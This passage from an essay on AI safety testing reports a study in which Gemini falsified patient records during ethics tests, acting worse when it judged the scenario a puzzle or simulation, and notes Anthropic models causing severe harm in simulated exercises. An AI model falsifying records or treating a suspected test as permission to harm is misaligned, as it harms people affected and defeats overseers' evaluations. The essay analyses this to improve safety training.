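A more specific objection comes from a 2026 study in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave Gemini three sets of ethical tests. In one, the model could falsify patient records to pass an audit. The team used another language model to find the runs in which Gemini had clearly reasoned that the situation was contrived, and to sort them by what Gemini thought was going on. Gemini acted unethically less often than usual when it suspected a trap or a safety test, but more often when it thought it was solving a puzzle or playing a part in a simulation. In one scenario, it recognised "a classic AI ethics test" but still falsified the data and admired the cleverness of the puzzle.

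The team points out that this is a correlation, so Gemini's suspicions may not have caused its choices. But the pattern matches what happened with Claude, and it weakens the case for making models suspicious in general. A model that thinks someone is judging its conduct has a reason to behave well, but one that thinks nothing around it is real may feel free to do anything. Telling a model that it might be in a test could lead it to either conclusion.

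A more capable system might also doubt that its testers want good behaviour. In one online story, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips spares humanity because its apparent escape into the real world might be another test. Readers objected that such an AI would have no reason to think that unseen testers cared about human beings. As with Pascal's mugger, it is just as easy to imagine testers who want the opposite.

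It seems safer to train a model to consider both that its actions may have real effects and that someone may be checking them, since harming an outsider is a bad choice in either case. The training would have to prevent the model from treating a suspected test as permission to do harm. Anthropic's results suggest that this is difficult, since even its newer models did severe harm in nearly a third of the simulated exercises.
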